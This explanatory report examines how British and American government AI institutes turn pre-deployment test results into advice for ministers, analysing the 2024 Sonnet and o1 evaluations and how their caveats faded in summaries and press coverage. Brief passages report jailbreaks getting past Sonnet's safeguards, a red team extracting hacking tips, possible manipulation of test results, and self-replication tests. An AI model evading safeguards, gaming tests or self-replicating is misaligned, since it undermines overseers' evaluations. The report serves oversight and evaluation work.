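# Turning pre-deployment AI test results into advice for ministers and other agencies

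## Government AI institutes, their tests and the people they advise

A pre-deployment test evaluates an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. Since late 2023 the British and American governments have each had a specialist body that runs such tests. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (UK AISI under both names). The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

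Staff at government AI institutes measure, for example, how many hacking exercises a model can complete or how much it helps with dangerous biology. Most of the ministers, security officials and regulators who may have to act on the results will never read the full account of the test, so somebody shortens it for them and decides which numbers to keep, and which caveats about what a result shows or how far it applies. Much of this happens in confidential papers, and outsiders can see only the parts that governments publish.

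### Two institutes, several names

The UK government set up its institute in November 2023, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, by making a temporary research team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) gave the reasons. Developers did most of the testing themselves, to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests need secret knowledge that only governments hold. Ministers also could not regulate AI well if they understood it poorly. The institute's first mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI", and passing on information was one of its three functions, alongside testing and research. Now called the AI Security Institute, it describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific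 understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

Peter Kyle, then the responsible minister, announced in Munich on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", while the department stated that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Those two statements are not entirely consistent. A year earlier, in describing its approach to evaluations, the AI Safety Institute (2024) had presented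 an experiment on biased career advice, in which a language model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time to a teenager with affluent parents and 13% of the time to one with less affluent parents. The new remit left no obvious place for such work, though research on how AI systems influence people's views continued.

UK AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the prime minister broke DSIT up. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for UK AISI and for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, close to a new AI Taskforce and a prime ministerial adviser on AI. The Institute for Government, a think tank, thought DSIT had made sense as a department and saw most of the reshuffle as a return to the arrangements that preceded DSIT. The move probably gives UK AISI's advice a more direct route to Downing Street.

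The Biden administration created US AISI in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency of the Commerce Department, to develop tests and guidance for advanced models. President Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". CAISI kept the testing role. It was to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, above all in cyber, biology and chemistry. It was also to assess foreign AI systems for backdoors, track international competition, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, so the office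 that tests American models also defends their makers' interests overseas.

The centre's name then changed again. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the centre's NIST home page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Most of the public documents on its testing predate this change and use the older names.

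UK AISI is much larger than CAISI, its American counterpart. Government funding for UK AISI totals £360 million, against about $10 million for CAISI in 2026, according to a New York Times article of May 2026 that The Indian Express ran as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. CAISI has since become harder to observe. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press story in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The version in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that CAISI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

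### What the tests are for

Neither institute licenses models or has the power to ban them. In its 2024 statement of approach, the AI Safety Institute described itself as "a secondary check" and not a regulator, took no responsibility for developers' release decisions, and said it did not aim to designate any system "safe". In *Our First Year*, published on the institute's first anniversary in November 2024, its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote that the tests "are not 'government safety certificates'" and that the institute never endorses the safety of a particular model. They said the tests give governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene".

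The reluctance is partly scientific. In the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, also from 2024, staff judged the science too young for anyone to certify a model with confidence. American officials have spoken more loosely about safety. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick imagining the centre as the place to go to ask "Is this a safe model?", and then promising not to regulate. A minister who hears that an institute has "checked" a model could easily take this as an assurance of safety, which the British testers expressly refuse to give.

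Ilott and Leung also warned that they could not release every result, because many contain sensitive material. They counted 16 models evaluated in the first year, while *Early lessons*, written slightly earlier, mentions published results for four. The dates do not match exactly, but clearly only some of the results were public from the start.

Neither body can compel anything, so a finding has an effect only if a developer or an official acts on it. In 2024 the government planned to put UK AISI on a statutory footing, which Ilott and Leung considered critical to its power and independence. Two years later, its access to unreleased models still depended on voluntary agreements.

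### How a pre-deployment test runs

An institute needs the developer's consent to test a model before release, and that consent can lapse. In September 2026 UK AISI disclosed in a letter that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. According to press reports that month, the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from British testers until a US review was complete. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was again testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Accounts differ on how much access had been lost in the meantime. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration blocked all testers outside the US. The Indian Express' *UK given access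 to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access.

The team writes much of its report before a model arrives. *Early lessons* describes a form of preregistration in which staff fix the tasks, the scoring, the comparisons and the general shape of the results, including the "headline statements to be expected". This saves time when a release is close and makes it harder to pick a flattering or alarming headline after seeing the numbers. However, the draft presumably has no place for behaviour that nobody expected.

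Testing then proceeds in tiers, an approach UK AISI described in 2024 as a pilot and an ideal it was still some way from reaching. The lightest tier runs large sets of automated questions and tasks, which takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the scores look worrying or surprising, staff spend another week or two tuning the model by hand, trying new attacks and bringing in some outside expertise. A large jump in capability triggers the heaviest tier, which takes several weeks and can include trials of whether people with the model do better at a task than people with a search engine. The institute warned that light testing has low accuracy and that nobody should make strong claims based on automated tests alone. When the testing window is short, officials may therefore have only the evidence that needs the most caveats.

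The institute wants a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, the ability to switch safeguards off, permission to train the model further, and regular conversations with the developer's engineers so that it can test properly. It aims to give the developer its findings before release. Xander Davies, who leads a UK AISI team that attacks models' safeguards, told The New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. His team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

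Findings also go to government, but the public documents describe this step in much less detail. In 2024 the institute was still working out how to tell a developer about a finding with national security implications, so the order of events may change when a finding is that serious.

### Reading a score

Suppose, as an invented example, that a new model completes 24 of 40 hacking exercises at the first attempt, a score of 60%.

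The score measures what the model can do under test conditions. Risk is the chance and scale of harm in the world, which also depends on factors outside the model. A model that can break into a practice network poses little risk if only a few vetted firms can use it, but much more if anyone can use it and hospitals have not fixed the same flaw. To assess risk from test results, evaluators need a risk model, a description of how what the model can do could lead to harm. Without one, the AI Security Institute admitted, "we cannot translate evaluation results into actual assessments of risks".

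Elicitation means prompting and equipping a model so that a test shows what it can do. The same model might complete 10 exercises when it can only write text and 24 once testers let it run commands, read the error messages and try again.

A reference model is an already available model that testers run on the same test for comparison. If the reference model completes 20 of the 40 exercises, the new model is ten points ahead. But if testers spent three weeks tuning tools for the new model and ran the old one with default settings, some of that lead may come from the tuning. *Early lessons* treats how much tuning each model should get as an open problem.

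Pass@N is the share of tasks a model solves at least once in N attempts. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a task on each independent try, it has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^N chance of solving it at least once in N tries. With *p* at 20% for every task, the expected Pass@1 is 20% and the expected Pass@10 is 89%. If instead the model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, both figures are 20%. A first-attempt score therefore doesn't determine the ten-attempt score, and readers need to know N to interpret either one. The relevant N depends on the threat. A hacker can often retry for hours, but somebody following bad laboratory instructions may get only one chance.

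The standard error shows how far an average score might shift if the testers had sampled other tasks of the same kind. For a share *p* of *n* tasks, it is roughly √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 24 of 40 exercises, it is 7.7 percentage points, and the usual 95% range, about two standard errors each way, is 45% to 75%. The ten-point lead over the reference model is smaller than its own standard error of about 11 points, assuming the two sets of results are independent. Comparing the models exercise by exercise can reduce that error. With 400 exercises, the standard error of the 60% score would fall to 2.4 points. But the standard error only covers chance in the choice of tasks, so a badly equipped model can get a score that is far too low with a very small standard error.

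A test score is often a lower bound on what a model can do. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right prompt or tool in the time they had. After release, many more people try to get the model to do the task, and they can add software, further training or tricks that did not exist during the test. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined attacker could. It also said that someone might manipulate future systems so that they fail particular tests.

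Test scores often understate what a model can do, but they can also overstate it. Scores can be too high when testers tune a model on the same tasks they then use to grade it, which UK AISI tries to prevent by using separate tasks for each. Automatic graders can score a model too high or too low. A score that understates what a model can do in a practice network may still overstate what it would achieve against a defended one.

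### Who receives the findings

The department's 2023 paper named policymakers, regulators, companies, international partners and the public as recipients. It did not list the decisions each would have to make, so readers have to infer them mostly from each recipient's powers.

Ministers decide whether to change the law, spend money or press a developer. For example, Narayan promised in an October 2026 speech to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover AI-driven attacks and "loss-of-control" risks. The prime minister's office judges whether a problem needs several departments to act at once or a call to another head of government. It has had unusually direct access to the testers, since the AI Security Institute's *About* page listed Leung in June 2026 as both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI Advisor.

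Security agencies need to know whether the threat has changed, and whether to warn the people who defend networks or watch for weapons programmes. In Britain these readers include the National Cyber Security Centre, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and, for criminal threats, the Home Office. CAISI's list of readers in 2025 included the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. Each regulator has legal powers in its own sector that the institutes lack, and must work out whether a finding affects products it already oversees.

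A model may go on sale in an allied country whatever that country's government thinks of the test. The government has to decide how far to rely on someone else's evidence and whether to run its own tests. In May 2026 Britain and Australia agreed that their institutes would share information on model capabilities and research findings, as announced in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

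### Four kinds of document

These readers do not all get the same paper. The invented score of 60% would look different in each of the following.

A technical report is the full account of a test, with methods, results and limitations. It would include the result of 24 out of 40, the standard error, the number of attempts, the tools the model had and the reference model's score. UK AISI and US AISI published joint reports of this kind in late 2024. A web summary is an institute's short public page about a test. It might include the 60% and the comparison with the reference model but omit the standard error.

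A briefing informs a minister or official without necessarily asking for a decision. It could replace the numerical test result with a statement that the new model is somewhat better at hacking than those already on sale. In a submission, civil servants ask a minister to make a decision and usually recommend one, such as writing to the developer or asking the National Cyber Security Centre to issue a warning. The test result is then considered alongside cost, law and diplomacy.

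Institutes write the first two at least partly for the public. Governments normally keep the other two confidential, so people outside government usually cannot check the wording that a minister saw before deciding.

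## The joint US–UK tests of 2024: results, caveats and published summaries

US AISI and UK AISI published their first joint findings in late 2024, on two models they had tested before release. Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October, and the institutes published a technical report and a web summary on it on 19 November. OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 5 December, and the institutes published a technical report and a web summary on it on 18 December. UK AISI posted the summaries on its own site on the same dates.

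Both models are long out of date, and nobody should judge current systems by their scores. The documents are useful because outsiders can trace a single result from the body of the technical report to the list of findings at the start of its chapter, then to the web summary, and then to how journalists and campaigners interpreted it.

The public got the results 28 days after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's. US AISI and UK AISI had shared their initial findings with Anthropic before Sonnet's release, and later did the same with OpenAI. At that stage a developer can still change a model's safeguards, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* noted in 2026 about a later model. OpenAI mentioned the institutes' tests in the o1 system card, its safety report on the model, but left out the results.

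### Who tested what

The institutes published jointly but mostly tested separately, helping each other with methods and interpretation. The regulatory news service MLex put "joint" in quotation marks in the title of its same-day notice, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

The Sonnet tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards, meaning how reliably the model refuses malicious requests when somebody tries to trick it. For o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on only the first three.

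In biology, US AISI used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark on practical laboratory research. They cover tasks such as working out what a DNA sequence encodes or what went wrong in a lab procedure. UK AISI also had biology findings for Sonnet and o1 but wrote that it was not publishing them "at this time", so the public biology results come only from US AISI. UK AISI gave no reason, though sensitivity is plausible given what its leaders had said about unpublished results.

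To test hacking ability, US AISI used Cybench, a set of 40 public challenges from four professional competitions. Each challenge hides a "flag", usually a random string, that the model must find by breaking into a practice system. UK AISI used 47 similar challenges, 15 of them public and 32 written privately. Its experts rated each one by the skill a person would need to solve it. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little or no knowledge of security, and an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience. The institutes warned that these ratings did not guarantee that the tasks resemble the work such people do.

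In the software and AI development tests, US AISI asked the models to improve machine-learning programs and scored the results on a scale where 0% is no improvement and 100% is the best human result. UK AISI ran 14 groups of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning.

In the hacking and software tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' program described the task and the available tools, and the model proposed a command. The program then ran the command in an isolated environment and sent back the output. This cycle repeated until the model succeeded or reached a limit, which was 100 messages on Cybench. Before the full run, staff tried the set-up on practice tasks and fixed what went wrong. With o1, some faults remained after the full run, so staff fixed more and ran everything again.

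In November, the institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with three reference models: its earlier version and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. In December, they compared o1 with the same three models and the upgraded Sonnet.

### The scores

The main published scores follow. The hacking scores are Pass@10, which allows ten attempts, and the others are averages over single attempts.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Its best reference model | o1 | Its best reference model |
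|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI, 40 Cybench challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI, non-expert hacking tasks | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK AISI, apprentice hacking tasks | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| US AISI, improving machine-learning programs | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI, software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI, general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

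Sonnet was ahead of its reference models on every row except Cybench, while o1 was ahead of its own only on Cybench. Some of the gaps were tiny. On apprentice tasks, for instance, Sonnet led by one task out of 14, with five solved against four.

Sonnet appears in both reports, with different scores. On UK AISI's apprentice tasks it scored 36% in November and 46% in December. On US AISI's machine-learning tasks it fell from 57% to 49%. The model was the same, but the tests had changed a little. UK AISI counted 14 apprentice tasks the first time and 13 the second, and US AISI raised the message limit from 60 to 100 and reported scores for eight tasks instead of nine. Changes like these moved Sonnet's score by about as much as many of the gaps between different models.

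The table gives two figures for o1 on the apprentice tasks because the institutes published both. In their o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI put o1 level with Sonnet at 46% in the findings list but gave it 36% in the results chapter. The web summary also has 36%. The results chapter lists 13 tasks, and no whole number of successes out of 13 rounds to 36%, though five out of 14 does. A few lines later, 36% also appears as o1's score on a narrower group, apprentice tasks in finding vulnerabilities, so somebody may have copied the wrong line. The public documents do not show which figure is correct, but on either one o1 did no better than Sonnet.

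The Sonnet report contains a smaller error. Its findings list gives 48% for the best reference model on the machine-learning tasks, while its detailed results give 46%. Neither error would be likely to change a decision, but someone who sees only one of these layers cannot notice them.

### The caveats, by kind

In both technical reports, the institutes wrote that the results "should not be interpreted as an indication of whether" a system is "safe or appropriate for release". They also listed many narrower limits, not all of which would skew the results in the same direction.

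Some of the results rest on very few tasks. Sonnet's 5% score in machine learning, for example, came from one success in 20 attempts, ten on each of two tasks. The institutes drew error bars of one standard error either side of each score, so a reader who took them for 95% confidence intervals would think the scores about twice as precise as they were.

The institutes had access for only "a limited period" and did not say how many days. They expected users to find techniques after release that would improve a model's performance or get past its safeguards.

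The institutes' methods for drawing out the models' full abilities were imperfect. UK AISI tried only one agent design for the hacking tasks. In the Sonnet test, both institutes had tuned their agents mainly for the two versions of Sonnet. They defended this as the cautious choice because it made them less likely to miss a real jump in dangerous ability, but admitted that it could produce arbitrary differences between models. UK AISI also found that some tasks had not run the intended number of times, and that it might have recorded technical faults as failures by the model.

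UK AISI reduced this worry for Sonnet by having staff give the model hints, or step in when it got stuck, on three hacking tasks it had failed. Sonnet made more progress but still did not complete any of them. UK AISI reported no such exercise for o1 and wrote that it could not assess the ceiling of o1's capabilities in the time it had.

US AISI and UK AISI tested an early version of o1 that had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and they adapted their agents to help it recover from errors. One result suggests that these problems may have persisted. On a set of 1,000 small tasks with sometimes faulty tools, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, while its predecessor, o1-preview, succeeded in 73%. The standard error of o1's score is about two points, so chance in the choice of tasks does not explain the gap. The gap could reflect a real weakness or a formatting fault that OpenAI later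 fixed. The institutes made no claims about other versions of o1.

That early version also lacked some of the mitigations that OpenAI planned for the public one. Their absence helps testers measure capability, because they learn little about what a model could do when it refuses a request. However, the public version may have refused requests that the tested version carried out.

The institutes spent much less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it. A determined user could spend more, on extra attempts or longer ones. How much this would improve results seems to depend on the model. US AISI and UK AISI found that halving the limit from 100 messages to 50 would have lowered Sonnet's Cybench score by less than one percentage point. o1 kept solving challenges late in its runs, after the other models had levelled off, so the limit may have lowered its score.

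Short access, weak elicitation, an early version and low spending all suggest that the scores are too low. But they could instead be too high, because Cybench and 15 of UK AISI's hacking challenges are public and a model may have seen the answers in training. UK AISI found that Sonnet did slightly worse on the private challenges, which is consistent with this, but it had too few tasks to draw a conclusion.

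The institutes also wrote that their tests "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities" between systems, even though most of the findings they published are comparisons. They seem to have meant that nobody should choose a product based on these results, since a different agent or budget might change the ranking.

Finally, the tests measured capabilities, and the institutes said that judging the size and probability of any harm would require considering other factors that they had not studied. On biology, US AISI wrote that it remained uncertain how o1's abilities would translate into real-world risks, and suggested trials in which people attempt laboratory work with a model's help. The Sonnet biology test covered ordinary research skills, not biological weapons.

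### A ten-point lead on 40 tasks

In US AISI's Cybench tests, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges at least once in ten attempts. The two best reference models, the upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview, solved 14 each. o1 therefore led by four tasks, or ten percentage points, and much depends on how one reads that gap.

The standard errors in the technical report follow from these counts. The institutes divided by one less than the number of tasks, which gives

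√(0.45 × 0.55 / 39) ≈ 8.0 points for o1, and

√(0.35 × 0.65 / 39) ≈ 7.6 points for each of the two reference models.

If the results were independent, the standard error of the gap would be √(8.0² + 7.6²), or about 11 points, which is larger than the ten-point lead. On this calculation, two equally able models would often be this far apart by chance.

However, the results are not independent, because every model attempted the same 40 challenges. If US AISI had picked an easier set, all the scores would have gone up together and the gap might have stayed about the same. The per-task results show a strong effect of this kind. All five models solved the same 11 challenges and failed the same 22, so their results differed on only seven.

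A paired comparison uses the difference between two models' results on each task. Compared with either of the two best reference models, o1 solved four challenges that the other model failed, and failed none that the other model solved. If each of those four counts as one and the remaining 36 count as zero, the average difference is ten percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.10 × 0.90 / 39), or about 4.8 points. The lead is about twice its standard error, which many researchers would treat as borderline evidence of a real difference.

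That approximation is rough because it rests on only four tasks. A more exact method is to assume that the two models are equally good, so that each task on which they differ is like a coin toss. The chance that o1 wins all four is then 1 in 16, or about 6%, and the chance that either model wins all four is 1 in 8. The result is therefore stronger than the independent calculation suggests, but falls short of the usual 5% standard.

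o1's lead also depends partly on luck in individual attempts. It solved three cryptography challenges that no other model solved, one in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in just one. If its true success rate on that last challenge was 10%, it had about a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts, which would have cut its lead to three tasks. The average success rate on a single attempt was 34.5% for o1 and 29.8% for the best reference model, a lead of only about five percentage points.

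Results differed on UK AISI's hacking tasks, where o1 scored 79% on non-expert tasks against 90% for Sonnet. If UK AISI used the same 29 non-expert tasks as in November, o1 solved three fewer tasks than Sonnet. At the apprentice level, o1 either matched Sonnet or did worse. UK AISI judged o1 to be within the margin of error of the best reference models at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and o1 solved no task in that area that every other model had failed.

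The institutes published figures that would have let a civil servant tell a minister that o1 was ten points better at hacking than the best existing model, or ten points worse. The fairest reading is probably that o1 was about as good as the models already on sale, with some sign of extra strength in cryptography.

### How o1's hacking result changed between layers

The body of the technical report includes the ten-attempt and single-attempt scores, the standard errors and the result on every Cybench challenge. The institutes kept the scores and the term Pass@10 in the list of findings at the start of the chapter, but left out the standard errors.

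The web page, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, also omitted that the score was Pass@10. It reported that the model solved "45% of all tasks", which most people would understand as 45% on the first try. The single-attempt figure was about ten points lower, a gap as large as o1's whole lead over the best reference model.

The o1 summary included the UK results for apprentice tasks but left out those for non-expert tasks, where o1 had also scored below Sonnet. The Sonnet summary had left out the non-expert results too, even though they favoured Sonnet, so the omission does not look like an attempt to make o1 look better. The harder tasks may have seemed more relevant.

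In the web summary, the institutes also included points missing from the findings list. They warned that smaller differences might fall within the margin of error, mentioned the three cryptography challenges and, most importantly, judged that o1 performed "largely" on a par with the reference models except in cryptography. The technical report covers the domains one at a time and gives no such overall judgement. For a reader with two minutes, that judgement is more useful than any of the percentages, and it agrees with the paired comparison. A shorter document can be clearer than the long one if its writers are willing to make a judgement.

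The layers are harder to compare because the current web pages may differ from what readers saw in 2024. The o1 page is marked as updated on 4 February 2025 and the Sonnet page on 20 March 2025, with no explanation on either of what changed.

The finding changed much more in the press. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, a later business-magazine article, reported "similar inherent cybersecurity risks" in o1 and GPT-4o, which it treated as the sole reference model. The institutes used four reference models and measured capability, not risk. GPT-4o was also the weakest of the five models on Cybench, scoring 27.5% to o1's 45%. The article added that o1 did worse than GPT-4o at general reasoning and coding, but UK AISI's o1 results in those areas include no scores for GPT-4o. On US AISI's machine-learning tasks, the nearest comparison available, o1 averaged 48% and GPT-4o 24%.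 The writer seems to have taken "the best reference model" in the web summary to mean GPT-4o throughout.

### Sonnet and the questions about DNA and proteins

US AISI gave Sonnet a programming tool with biology software and had it answer 600 multiple-choice questions about DNA and protein sequences. In the body of the Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI described its performance as "slightly better than human experts". In the findings list, they omitted "slightly" and wrote that Sonnet could use tools to "exceed" the performance of the reference models and of human experts.

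The comparison with experts is less certain than it looks because the human score is partly an estimate. The experts were allowed to skip questions and the models were not, so US AISI made a reasonable correction, crediting the experts with the score of a random guess on each question they skipped.

The multiple-choice format helped the models too. In the o1 test a month later, US AISI removed the answer options from 200 questions of this kind, and o1 and most of the reference models did worse. Some of the wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 instead of 379, so the drop may make the models' understanding look worse than it was. Still, part of the earlier success probably came from ruling out bad options.

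US AISI and UK AISI's web page, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, states that tools raised Sonnet's performance, "at times exceeding measured human expert baselines". This is vaguer than the report, which names the question set where this happened, and it leaves out the report's mention of DNA and proteins. But the institutes also included the less striking result that, without tools, Sonnet was comparable to the reference models and well below the experts in most areas.

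The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, wrote that Sonnet could match and at times exceed experts at interpreting and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, and that this could help malicious actors manipulate pathogens or engineer harmful agents. The first claim is a fair account of the finding, and more specific than the web summary. The group did not mention that the questions were multiple-choice, or that experts had clearly beaten Sonnet at planning molecular cloning and troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

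The second part is an inference about risk that US AISI had not drawn. It has some basis, since US AISI thought that questions on sequences, cloning and procedures might be especially relevant to biological risk. But the test measured none of the many steps between answering such questions and making a dangerous agent.

Raconteur wrote that Sonnet "far outperformed" other models in biological research. The institutes had described its performance without tools as comparable to that of the other models. With tools, Sonnet beat the reference models on the DNA and protein questions, and the article seems to have generalized that result to all biological research.

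### Sonnet's safeguards

US AISI and UK AISI both found that existing methods of tricking a model into answering malicious requests usually worked on Sonnet. They described this as consistent with earlier research on other public systems. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person.

According to the body of the report, software graded most of the answers and staff checked samples of its work. Many of the tests recorded only whether the model went along with a request, not whether its answer was correct. A useless answer to a malicious request can therefore count as a failure of the safeguards, though UK AISI tried to account for this by checking whether the tricks used to get past the safeguards made the model worse at harmless science questions.

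The web summary is close to the report, and more carefully worded here than on the other two findings. US AISI and UK AISI kept the comparison with other systems. They said the results applied to the version of the safeguards they had tested, that a developer may have other measures against misuse, and that the results "cannot on their own determine the model's risks". This is the only place in either web summary where they clearly distinguished a result from the risk.

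The web summary goes further than the technical report in one respect. In the summary, the institutes wrote that the model gave answers "that should have been prevented", although they had said in the report that their tests were not meant to determine which requests a model should refuse. They gave a similar warning in the summary, that what counts as harmful is often subjective, but it comes a few lines earlier and would be easy to miss.

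The Center for AI Policy then repeated that Sonnet gave answers that should have been prevented, but left out the warning. It compared the result to a product failing key safety tests, which it said would lead to a recall in any other industry. The institutes had set no pass mark, so Sonnet could not have failed in this sense. The group did repeat that other AI systems had similar weaknesses, which weakens the case for recalling Sonnet in particular.

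It also repeated the caveat about limited time and treated it as a reason for greater concern, because users would probably find more ways around the safeguards. The institutes had made the same prediction. This use of the caveat is correct, because a short test that has already found weaknesses probably missed others. Many readers assume instead that a caveat makes a finding less worrying.

Raconteur wrote that Sonnet's guardrails were "less robust". The institutes had published no safeguard tests for o1, the other model in the article, so their published results did not support this ranking. Further down, the article reported that every model UK AISI had tested was vulnerable.

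### Which caveats survived

The table below follows eight caveats through the layers. The third and fourth columns cover the web summaries and the advocacy group's account of Sonnet, and the last covers the magazine's account of both models.

| Caveat | Body of technical reports | Findings lists | Web summaries | Center for AI Policy | Raconteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results do not show whether a model is safe to release | Yes | No | No | No | Only as a claim by unnamed critics |
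| Scores have margins of error | Yes, with figures | No | Yes, in words | No | No |
| Hacking scores allow ten attempts | Yes | Yes | No | No hacking scores | No hacking scores |
| Testing time was short | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Testers spent little on each task | Yes | No | Only as "finite resources" | Only as limited resources | No |
| The early o1 had trouble with tools | Yes | No | Yes | Not about o1 | Yes, as a fault in o1 |
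| The early o1 lacked some mitigations | Yes | No | No | Not about o1 | No |
| Capability or safeguard results alone do not establish risk | Yes | No | Only for Sonnet's safeguards | No | No |

The findings lists have the fewest caveats, presumably because the institutes saw no need to repeat them when the full set was in the same document. But these lists are the easiest part of a report to copy into a shorter document, and anyone who did so would have included the scores but left out nearly all the caveats.

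The institutes restored some of the caveats in their web summaries. Most of these fit in one plain sentence, such as that time was short or that small differences may mean nothing. The institutes left out Pass@10, which takes some explaining. They also left out the statement about release, but that can't be for the same reason, because it is short and easy to understand. It also matters more to a minister than any other line in the reports. The summaries call the findings "preliminary", but a reader could still take them as findings that a model is safe.

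Raconteur magazine changed the meaning of two caveats. The institutes had mentioned o1's trouble with tools to explain why its scores might be too low, but Raconteur presented it as a defect of the product. The article also reported that "some" people thought such tests could not show whether a model was safe, because institutes in different countries use different methods. The institutes themselves had given that warning about their own results on the first page of both technical reports.

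## Who turns test results into advice inside the institutes

UK AISI employs several kinds of staff to explain its research to the rest of government. Researchers run the tests and write up what they find. Strategy and Delivery Advisers, who work inside the research teams, help get the findings to other officials. A central Strategy team takes the lead in advising ministers, and other staff brief departments and show them what AI models can do.

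This account comes from official biographies and from job adverts that were online between April 2025 and August 2026. The adverts show what the institute intended people to do, not what they actually did in the job. They probably also make the work sound more influential than it is, because the institute writes them to attract applicants. None of them describes the whole route from a test to a minister, so the order of the steps is inferred from the duties they list.

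### Researchers

The AI Security Institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team tests models' hacking abilities before release and studies whether people could lose control of them. The institute described the team as a blend of technical staff and generalists in its *Strategy and Delivery Adviser* job advert, online in January 2026. The team built RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model could copy itself across the internet.

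Researchers in such a team see all the scores, the logs of each attempt and the runs that crashed. They produce the technical findings that everyone else relies on. Apart from mistakes in the test itself, their main risk is probably leaving out what seems obvious to them. Someone who works with hacking scores every day knows that the tests often allow ten attempts, but may not think to tell a reader who has never seen such a score.

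Other researchers work closer to policy. The Strategic Awareness team studied where AI was heading, watched for warning signs and wrote briefs for decision-makers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist* advert of October 2025. Its scientists might analyse test results, interview experts or make forecasts. They would work with policy advisers and specialists in communicating findings. The institute wanted people who cared more about "direct policy impact" than academic novelty and could turn scientific results into "compelling narratives".

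That last skill carries a risk, because test results often do not form a neat story. In the 2024 tests, o1 beat Sonnet on one set of hacking tasks and did worse on another. An author looking for a story of steady progress could report only the first result without writing anything false.

### Advisers inside the research teams

The AI Security Institute calls strategy and delivery "a profession unique to AISI", which combines strategy, policy, project management and other work. It wanted the cyber team's adviser to "translate complex research for policy makers", and also to deal with lawyers and finance staff, manage contractors and keep the building of new tests on schedule.

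In July 2026 the AI Security Institute advertised a similar post, *Strategy & Delivery Adviser*, in its Societal Impacts team, which runs large experiments on how AI influences people. The duties included drafting policy reports, giving presentations and briefing counterparts in government and AI companies. The adviser would do no research but had to understand "what a study is doing and why". The institute warned that the job might not suit people who need to be the expert in the room before they act.

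Both adverts list communicating with people outside the team as the last of five areas of work. The order may mean little, but most of the other duties concern getting research done.

These advisers can hear about a finding early and ask the researchers what it means, but they may still not know the result's weak points. For example, an adviser could correctly report that a new model scored ten points higher than the reference model without knowing that the testers had tuned their tools only for the new model. A researcher would probably spot the omission, but only after seeing the draft.

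The advisers may also lack the standing to tell researchers that a finding sounds stronger than the evidence. The cyber team's post paid £40,415 to £48,620, while the AI Security Institute advertised total packages of £65,000 to £145,000 for research scientists. Pay is a crude guide to influence, and the gap partly reflects what AI companies would pay the same scientists, but an adviser might still hesitate to challenge a much better-paid researcher.

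### The Strategy team

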